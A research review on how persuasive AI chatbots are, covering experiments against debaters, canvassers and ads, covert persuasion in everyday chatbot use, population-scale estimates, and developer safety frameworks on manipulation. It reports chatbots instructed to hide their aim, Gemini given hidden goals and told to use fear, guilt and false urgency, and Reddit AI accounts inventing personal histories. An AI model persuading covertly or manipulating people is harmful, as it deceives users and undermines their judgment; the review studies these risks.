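There was no group without persuasion, so part of each rise may have had other causes, but this doesn't affect the difference of almost 7 points between the groups. Some participants may also have understated how much they changed because they didn't want to admit that a campaign's chatbot had influenced them.

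The warning in *Just the Facts* made no clear difference, but that experiment was much smaller and used a different notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, which gives people a stronger reason to distrust it than an open attempt to persuade would. Their experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from this detail.

People who learn that an AI chose its facts to support one side should be less persuaded by those facts. But attitude ratings can't show whether moving half as far is the right adjustment, or whether people also dismissed accurate information that should have changed their minds.

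Participants in the US election experiment received no such notice. Nature Asia (2025) describes the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, but the instructions for the US experiment described the AI as neutral. If a notice reduces persuasion about candidates as much as it did about policies, the US effects would have been even smaller with one.

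Rauchfleisch and Jungherr paid people to take part and required at least two rounds of conversation. Outside a study, someone who reads a notice that a campaign's chatbot was instructed to persuade them can close the window, so notices could reduce a campaign's influence by more than half. The reduction could also be smaller if people see such notices every day and stop reading them, or if the campaign lies about its aim.

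## AI compared with debaters, canvassers and campaign advertisements

The UK experiments compared talking to an AI with a neutral chat or a written message, so they can't show whether a skilled person would have changed more minds than the AI.

The evidence available in 2025 suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a scale with a standard deviation of 30 points, the upper end of that interval is an average advantage of about 3 points for AI.

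This average no longer describes current models. The search for studies ended on May 22, 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to write a single message of under 200 words, and only five involved a conversation. The average didn't describe the older models very well either, since about three-quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies. When the researchers tried to separate the effects of model, format and subject, GPT-3 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4. This is hard to believe, and probably means 12 results are too few for such an analysis.

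*This House Debates AI* reports a similar tie against stronger opponents. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, had a win rate of 51.2% in 100 debates with 20 experienced debaters. But the raters judged who had debated better, so the win rate doesn't show whether the debates changed anyone's mind.

### Prize money, practice and coaching

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four preregistered experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, then chatted by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated the policy again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

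The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade with information. The outcome was again an attitude rating. The table shows how much each group of people shifted these ratings compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
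| Lay people selected by tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, same prizes, about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Same pay and prizes, about 16 paid hours in total | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, same prizes, a week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |

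The selected lay people were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies that every group argued for. Both groups earned a bonus for each conversation, usually £8 to £10, which was larger the better they did relative to the AI.

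The elite debaters moved people almost twice as far as random lay people did. Comparing AI with ordinary participants, as the paid quiz did, can therefore show a much larger lead for AI than comparing it with skilled persuaders would.

Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI, read its instructions, see how far they had moved the other person in each of their past conversations, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect grew by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

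This was the first time the debaters had received feedback on how persuasive they were. Competitive debating trains people to impress judges, which may not help much in changing the mind of someone who disagrees, and eight hours is a short time to learn a different skill. Brief coaching didn't close the gap, but months of practice with feedback might do more.

No individual clearly beat the AI either. The highest estimate for any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Each person's estimate is adjusted toward their group's average, because people had few conversations each, with group averages ranging from 8 to 25. If the change in attitude varies by 20 points from one conversation to the next, 18 conversations measure a person's effect to within about 9 points. The experiments are therefore strong evidence about debaters as a group but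 could easily have missed one exceptional persuader.

### AI at human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and started almost instantly. Over six replies, that comes to more than 1,700 words from the AI and about 320 from a debater.

To test how much speed and message length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted some of the AI models in the second experiment. These models waited about 92 seconds before replying and kept their messages to around 51 words. They moved people about as far as the coached debaters did, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI moved people 4.2 points further than the restricted AI.

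This suggests that the AI was no better than a good debater at choosing what to say in 50 words. Its advantage came from how much it could say in the time available. The extra text had diminishing returns, since the AI wrote more than five times as many words per reply as the debaters but shifted people's views only about one and a half times as much.

The restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A long wait might also annoy people, but participants' ratings suggest that the content mattered most. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 or 7 points.

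Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it makes, which had also correlated with persuasion in the earlier UK experiments. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. When they controlled for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly in persuasiveness.

The coached debaters don't fit this explanation so well. The reported increase implies that they made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. Going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. If the same proportional drop in claims always reduced the effect by the same amount, going from 12 to 4.6 should have reduced it by another 3.6 points. Either the debaters persuaded people more with each claim, or something else in the longer messages helped the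 AI.

The chat page also made the humans slower than they might be elsewhere, because they could not paste in text or type while waiting for the other person's reply. The researchers set these rules partly to keep people from using AI-written answers. Outside the study, a campaign worker with a file of prepared arguments could close some of the gap. Testing a slowed AI helps explain the advantage, but the unrestricted AI is closer to what people would meet in practice, where nobody will force an AI to write slowly.

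### Campaign advertisements

Political campaigns reach far more voters through advertisements than through debaters, so advertisements may be the more relevant comparison for AI. In 2026, another team reported two survey experiments that tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with 19,145 people. The models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did, whereas earlier research had found no advantage over ordinary campaign methods.

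In the second experiment, the AI argued against the participant's original position on immigration or the minimum wage. With the answers reduced to two categories, the effects compared with a placebo were 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. These figures can't be compared directly with average shifts in points on a scale, and neither can counts of people who cross the middle of a scale.

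The result also doesn't show that AI makes better arguments than campaign staff do. In a conversation, the AI can reply to objections, and the person spends much more time than they would on an advertisement. In the earlier UK experiments, an AI conversation beat a 200-word message from an AI by about 3 points, so the conversation format probably explains part of the lead over advertisements. But advertisements can reach people who would never agree to chat about politics.

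These experiments also give mixed evidence on whether using facts makes AI more persuasive. Telling the models to use information raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Across all the conversations, suggesting concrete actions, such as signing a petition, was associated with larger changes, while citing sources and numbers had no clear relationship with the size of the change. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the correlations may not reflect the tactics' effects.

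### Petitions and real money

Changing a rating requires no real effort or commitment from a participant. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can also get people to act. They asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organization.

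A conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. In the first experiment, instructing the AI to use information raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it got no more signatures than the others. In the second, using information raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. The most effective strategy, at 23.7 points, let the AI combine all the others, including getting people to plan when they would act and asking for a small commitment first.

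Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. This is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because the study compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and a rough calculation gives intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The strategies used by the eight versions also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

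A more convincing sign that belief and action respond differently is that attitudes moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Many signers evidently needed prompting more than new reasons. A rise in signatures therefore doesn't show that anyone now thinks, for example, that nuclear war is more likely, and people can change their estimate of that probability a great deal without signing anything.

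Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against professional fundraisers in the last of their four experiments with human persuaders. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

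Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect was estimated imprecisely. The first version of the paper put it at 6.4 pence, with an interval from zero to 12.8, and put Claude's effect at 17.2 pence. If the canvassers' true effect was near the top of that interval, Claude did less than twice as well.

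The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, presumably most of them spoken, so much of that experience may not have helped when they had to type. The researchers also didn't test a slowed-down AI in this comparison. Writing more in the same time may also explain why Claude raised more money, but the tie with the debaters doesn't establish that, especially since information had so little effect on petitions.

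The size of the effect also depends on the request. In the first petition experiment, AI raised donations to the organizations behind the petitions by 4.9% of the bonus, compared with 21.3% for Save the Children.

### Asking for money and giving advice

AI had no detectable effect on charitable giving in an experiment where it was only supposed to advise. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without discussing it.

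| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The published test results imply that the effect of AI advice on the average donation was between a fall of about £10 and a rise of about £1. The largest plausible increase is therefore about 1% of the prize, far below the 21% by which Claude raised giving from the £1 bonus. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments.

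The most obvious difference is that Claude had instructions to get a donation, while ChatGPT and the human advisers were told only what the decision was and that someone would ask for their advice. ChatGPT suggested an amount in 64% of its conversations. Its average suggestion was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90 and only about £6 more than people gave without advice. If everyone who heard a number had moved their donation 40% of the way toward it, the average donation would have risen by less than £2, too little for this experiment to detect.

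ChatGPT also affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. An adviser that had argued for giving all the money to charity might have had a much larger effect, in either direction.

Participants found the AI's advice considerably more convincing than the human advice and trusted it more, but their decisions did not differ. The AI Impacts poll found a similar mismatch between ratings and effects.

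The stakes also differed. Promising £20 from a possible £97 prize may take more thought than giving up 20 pence from a £1 bonus, even if the chance of winning the prize is small. Maier and colleagues also told people truthfully whether their adviser was an AI, which the fundraising experiment did not do. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the money and the labels the same and randomly telling the AI either to advise or to raise as much as it can.

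### What "superhuman" can mean here

AI is superhuman at persuasion in the limited sense that, in a short text chat with a stranger, it changes attitudes more than any group of people researchers have tested against it. Elite debaters were still less persuasive than AI when they were offered large prizes and could choose their subject. But AI's lead over the best of them was 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, and it disappeared when the AI had to write at their pace.

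The advantage also shrinks over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, a median of 10 months after the first two experiments and about 5 months after the other two. The effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader was an AI or a person. Participants from the fundraising experiment got a new £1 bonus, and the earlier conversation no longer detectably affected how much they gave.

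Text conversations favor AI because it can write 294 words almost instantly. Most human persuasion happens aloud, where delivering that many words takes about two minutes. Canvassers can also use their voice and facial expressions, although earlier research found that video messages were only slightly more persuasive than written ones. All the human persuaders in these experiments were strangers, whereas a friend or family doctor starts with trust that neither a debater nor an AI has.

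The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid to stay. People who would rather hang up are a harder test, and an older AI did badly with them. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied telephone calls to people in China who were late in repaying loans. The lender handed debts above a certain size to human callers, so the researchers compared debts just below that size with debts just above it. After a month, the AI callers had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers, and were still about 5 points behind after a year.

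In a separate randomized experiment, borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to follow through. Choi and colleagues suggest that breaking a promise to a machine may feel less wrong. The lender upgraded its system in 2021, so the poor results are weak evidence about what current voice models can do. But if people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, better arguments alone may not remove the AI's disadvantage.

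## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use

Most people open a chatbot to get something done, and politics may never come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues for a political position only if the user raises the subject.

Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups in a preregistered experiment that lasted eight weeks:

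- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

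Like the other political studies, this one measured attitudes rather than probabilities. A 21-point shift means that about one person in five gave a different answer because of the conversation.

The open conversation was at least as persuasive as similar conversations in other studies. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, four models produced shifts of 12 to 19 points on a two-way measure. Kalla's participants were therefore not unusually hard to persuade, so the small covert effect must have another cause.

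The sample is large enough to rule out a big covert effect. If the three groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out, a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, which gives a rough range of −0.05 to 0.12 for the covert effect. Adjusting for people's original attitudes would narrow this range, and dropouts would widen it. The effect may well be zero, and even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

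The timing of the final survey also matters, but it can explain only part of the gap between the open and covert effects. The effects of arguments spread over eight weeks have time to fade before the survey, while a conversation's effect is strongest right after it ends. In the UK political experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect was measured at its peak and faded at that rate, it would be about 0.14 a month later, still four times the covert effect.

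### Rare exposure or weaker persuasion

The covert effect is 9.4% of the open one. This could be because about one participant in ten raised the policy and the covert arguments moved them as far as the open conversation did, or because everyone raised it but the covert arguments moved each person only a tenth as far.

If exposure was rare, the covert chatbot may be as persuasive as chatbots in survey experiments, and its influence would grow as people discuss politics with chatbots more often. But if its arguments were weak, more political conversations would increase its influence much less.

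Covert arguments in everyday chatbot use are likely to be weaker than those in an open conversation about the subject. Someone who asks for help with a household budget may get one sentence about tax policy while thinking about the budget. An open conversation has room for evidence and replies to objections. Even the short replies that Costello and colleagues tested against conspiracy beliefs added up to an average of 588 words from the AI on a single subject.

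Hiding the aim, on the other hand, should make each argument more effective. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two US studies with about 3,200 people, in which a warning before the conversation reduced the shift in people's views by about 46%, much as revealing the chatbot's instructions did in the UK. Not every warning has made a clear difference, so it is uncertain how much secrecy helps. But secrecy is unlikely to be the reason the covert chatbot did so badly.

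Researchers could settle much of this with conversation logs. They could count the people who raised the policy, then compare those who used the covert chatbot with those who used an ordinary one. This comparison is fair as long as the two chatbots behave identically until the topic first comes up, because the covert one then can't affect who raises it. Comparing people who raised the policy often with people who raised it once would not be fair, because those who keep asking may be more open to changing their minds, or the chatbot's arguments may have made them curious.

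Researchers could also vary exposure directly by asking a random half of each group to discuss the policy with their chatbot once. If the covert chatbot then moved people by 0.3 standard deviations, rare exposure would explain most of the original result. A shift of 0.05 would mean that the arguments were weak.

### How few people will talk politics with a chatbot

Persuasion is harder for an outside group, such as a campaign, than it was for the covert chatbot, because the group must first get people to talk to its chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments measure only the second step, since they pay people to complete the first.

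To measure the first step, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms in early 2025 that invited people to chat with an AI. One campaign offered no reward, and the other offered a $1 gift card.

| | No payment | $1 payment |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the advertisement | 14,523 | 8,253 |
| Clicked on it, or took the survey | 650 clicks | 248 took the survey |
| Wrote at least one message | 55 (0.4%) | 102 (1.2%) |
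| Wrote at least two messages | not reported | 73 (0.9%) |

Even among the people who came for the dollar, 59% wrote nothing to the chatbot, so they saw only its opening line, which contained no arguments.

These rates are probably higher than a campaign would get. Chen and colleagues note that people respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. But a chatbot that offered something useful, such as help with finding a polling place, might attract more people than an invitation to discuss immigration policy.

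### From one conversation to a whole population

A simple formula combines exposure with persuasiveness:

population effect = share reached × share who engage × shift × retention

In one of their survey experiments, with 5,198 people, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. They put its effect at about 13 percentage points right after the conversation and about 5 points some five weeks later, which is a retention of 38%. Suppose a campaign shows the $1 advertisement to half of all American adults, or 130 million people, and 0.88% of them have a conversation of at least two messages. The effect on the whole adult population is then

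0.5 × 0.0088 × 13 × 0.38 = 0.022 points

That is about 57,000 people out of 260 million who would give a different answer about immigration policy. Many of them would still vote the same way as before, though Chen and colleagues describe the 57,000 as votes.

Because the formula multiplies its terms, the population effect has the most room to grow through the smallest one, the share of people who talk to the chatbot. Raising that share from 0.88% to 10% would raise the effect from 0.022 to 0.25 points. A chatbot as persuasive as the one in Kalla's open conversation, with a shift of 21 points instead of 13, would raise it only to 0.035.

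The formula also assumes that the people who engage are as persuadable as the people in the survey experiment, which may not be true. Chen and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that people from Prolific, the paid survey site used for their experiments, engaged more willingly than people who came through the Meta advertisements. A shift of 13 points may therefore be too high an estimate for the people who came through the advertisements.

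Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The lowest figure comes from recruiting on Prolific, which had only about 110,000 active US users, enough to persuade about 5,500 people. More importantly, Chen and colleagues assume that a chatbot works as well outside the survey as in it, but that an advertisement has only 1% of its survey effect. That 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted, and they chose it to be cautious about advertisements. The median guess was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter, so the estimates don't show that chatbots are cheaper.

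### When the persuader already has people's attention

The company that runs a popular assistant doesn't need to advertise for conversations. If the company, or someone else who gained control of the assistant's instructions, slanted its answers, they would reach a large share of people from the start. Kalla's covert chatbot resembles this situation.

Suppose 40% of adults regularly use one assistant, which covertly argues for one side of an economic policy. Kalla's estimate of 1 percentage point already accounts for how often the topic came up. But Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's own view, whereas an assistant arguing for one side can persuade only the users who don't already agree with it. If half of its users don't already agree, the effect on the population is 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2 percentage points, or about 520,000 people. This is about nine times the effect of the advertising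 campaign in the earlier example.

A 1-point effect, if real, would be tiny for each user but could still matter across a country. The true effect could also be zero, and only a larger experiment could distinguish between the two possibilities.

An audit might also expose a slanted assistant. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes one in which 160 US users asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts just before the midterm elections, and two AI judges rated the answers for partisan slant. Auditors who use fresh accounts could miss an assistant that adapts its arguments to what it remembers about each user, so testing people's own accounts gives a better chance of catching it.

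### The dispute over real-world effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI persuaded people in ordinary life as well as it does in studies, the results should be visible by now. One campaign in the 2026 US midterms used AI chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those who did, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or at most about 0.3% of everyone texted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

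The reply rate is the most useful of these figures, and it is close to what Chen and colleagues found on Meta. The argument from the polls is much weaker, because advertisements made with AI are still advertisements and polls miss for many reasons. A four-point polling error would hide a 0.2-point effect. The midterms are evidence against very large effects, but they can't rule out small ones that still matter.

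Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, reaches a similar conclusion for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Linch places current systems somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, and gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments. This is consistent with *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which AI beat champion debaters, because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and changing what whole groups think is normal. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

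Linch mentions one case where AI persuasion seemed to work outside a survey. Researchers in Zurich covertly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the AI accounts seemed to persuade better than nearly all human users. Some of the accounts invented personal histories to support their arguments. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

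That experiment is weak evidence. People on the forum had asked for counterarguments, so they were already paying attention when the AI replied. The experiment compared the AI with whoever else chose to post, and a user who publicly credits a comment with changing their view may have changed it only slightly or only for a day. It does suggest that people will engage with persuasive AI text on a forum where they already go to argue, when they don't know its source.

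### Trust, long relationships and close elections

The failures Tadepalli lists all involve strangers competing for attention. An assistant that someone has used for years, for work and medical questions as well as politics, is better placed to persuade them. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust and form attachments to them.

Kalla's experiment is some evidence against this, since eight weeks of use gave the covert chatbot time to earn trust. But eight weeks with a chatbot built for a study differs from years with one's own assistant. Longer contact also doesn't always help a persuader, as Claude lost influence over the course of the paid quiz. However, an assistant that is accurate on nearly everything and slanted on one subject would give its users fewer chances to catch it being wrong.

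An assistant could also slant its answers on many subjects at once. If it shifted attitudes on 20 issues in the same political direction, each by 0.034 standard deviations, the average person's score across all 20 would move by the same amount as on a single issue. But people differ less on an average of 20 answers than on one answer, so the shift would be larger when measured in standard deviations of the combined score. If attitudes on any two issues had a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 0.07 standard deviations, which is twice the effect on one issue but still only a fifth of the effect of Kalla's open conversation.

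*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the possibility that a future AI could influence a person's friends, colleagues and social media as well as the person. People find it hard to hold a view that everyone they trust has given up. Kalla's experiment can't test this because it changed individual participants' chatbots but not those of most people around them. If participants had passed the chatbot's arguments on to friends, the experiment would have missed the effect on those friends. The paper's argument concerns systems far more capable and more widely embedded than a chatbot that tries to persuade only when a topic comes up, so today's small effects are only weak evidence against it.

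Very small effects could also decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. A shift of 0.022 points, as in the advertising example, would be about 1,300 people out of six million voters.

But that figure is for opinions on immigration policy, and people change their minds about presidential candidates much less easily. The US experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests an immediate effect of roughly 1.3 points on vote choice for each side, and about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained after a month. At those rates, the same advertising campaign would change about 90 votes in Florida. An assistant used by 40% of voters, one in ten of whom discussed the election with it, would change about 800. Each vote that switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so only the assistant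 could have reversed the result.

Both estimates assume that nobody is persuading voters in the other direction. They also depend on picking the right election, since few are that close and nobody knows in advance which ones will be. The weather or the layout of a ballot can decide an election with a margin of 537 votes, so a persuader could decide one without being especially powerful.

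## What should count as evidence of dangerous persuasive power

Companies and regulators have to judge whether a model is dangerously persuasive before it has had time to affect an election, and often before the public can use it. The main published policies either omit persuasion or describe it without specifying how large a shift in people's beliefs would count as dangerous.

### What developers and public bodies would accept as proof

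The beta version of OpenAI's safety framework tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and models acting on their own. It graded each risk from "low", meaning not yet a significant problem, to "critical". The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of risk and no longer includes persuasion. OpenAI explained that it already prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views. Under this version, even a very large persuasive effect would not by itself trigger the framework's safeguards.

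thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that persuasion is no longer even a category for research. Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

One argument for OpenAI's decision is that persuasion may not belong in a framework for severe harm, because it usually does its damage slowly and the eight-week trial of a covert chatbot found almost no effect. But the ban OpenAI cited only restricts how people may use a model, and OpenAI can't know how much harm a violation would do unless it measures what the model can achieve. The ban also concerns politics, while a persuasive model could influence how people invest or treat an illness.

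Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and would likely add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for "substantially" or "severe".

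Google DeepMind uses its own tests and expert judgment to decide whether a model is close to the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to make a detailed case that the remaining risk is acceptable before a general release. As part of this, it may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company justifies its releases by pointing to the others, the total risk can grow without any one release seeming to add much.

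xAI also tests for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as a dual-use capability next to weapons and cybersecurity.

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that AI companies can follow to comply with its AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which it defines as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must set measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model has not reached. They may use different criteria for some other risks if levels don't suit, but not for manipulation. A signatory therefore can't leave manipulation out of the framework it gives the EU, even if a framework it publishes elsewhere omits it.

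The code still lets each company choose its own levels, so one could set its limit at a 10-point shift and another at 30. It is more specific about test quality, requiring that tests be reproducible, that samples be large enough, and that testers try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a likely wrongdoer would. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, officials and companies have also discussed how to test manipulation in realistic settings, such as chatbots and apps built by other firms.

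The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, studies what makes AI persuasive and under what conditions. That work calls for measurements rather than a threshold. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes the Institute's trials with nearly 100,000 people, in which leading models produced shifts of 12 to 16 points. Gausen calls randomized trials the gold standard. An automated test can find a persuasive argument in a model's response, but the argument's effect depends on who reads it and what they already believe.

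The Institute also studies AI that tries to form relationships with its users. Over time, people wanted more of the AI's company but enjoyed it less. Ratings taken before and after one conversation would not detect this kind of influence.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Changing someone's mind isn't harmful in itself. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) contrasts an AI that gives a person facts to help them make a good health decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad one. The underlying research, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information.

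Under this definition, manipulation always harms people by failing to respect their judgment, even if it doesn't work. If it works, it may also lead them to believe or do something bad for them. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) had argued earlier, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, that efforts to limit harm concentrate on results.

Google DeepMind researchers measured both with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or getting the person to choose a riskier investment. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone or make things up in the other half.

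An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. Gemini used at least one of them in 30.3% of its responses when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

The extra manipulation often made no clear difference. On policy questions, both versions of Gemini changed people's views more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on another group with more. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to fear mainly when someone is already resisting.

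The results also depended on the subject and the country. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A test on one subject in one country is therefore weak evidence about other subjects or countries.

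Besides asking for ratings, the researchers gave people the chance to act, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus of up to $3 for a cause. But the causes were invented and the sums small, because deliberately causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical. The study can show that a model influences people more than a set of cards does, but it can't show the severe scale of harm that Google DeepMind's threshold requires. King also warns that behavior in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside it.

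More seriously, the list of tactics leaves out one-sided selection of facts. In the UK political experiments, telling the AI to use facts and evidence persuaded people most, and an AI can mislead people about a conspiracy theory using only accurate claims. A model that misled people this way would get a perfect score on the eight tactics.

### Willingness and success

Some benchmarks measure how often a model complies when asked to persuade people of something harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* is one example. Such tests are quick and cheap, and they can cover subjects like terrorist recruitment, where a persuasion trial with real people would be unethical.

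Measures of how often a model complies with requests to persuade don't show whether its attempts would work. A model that always complies but persuades poorly may do less harm than a skilled one that rarely complies. Compliance also varies with the subject. Claude models almost never complied with requests about radicalization, yet Claude Opus 4.6 readily argued for conspiracy theories.

Simulated users can distort the picture too. In Google DeepMind's study, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

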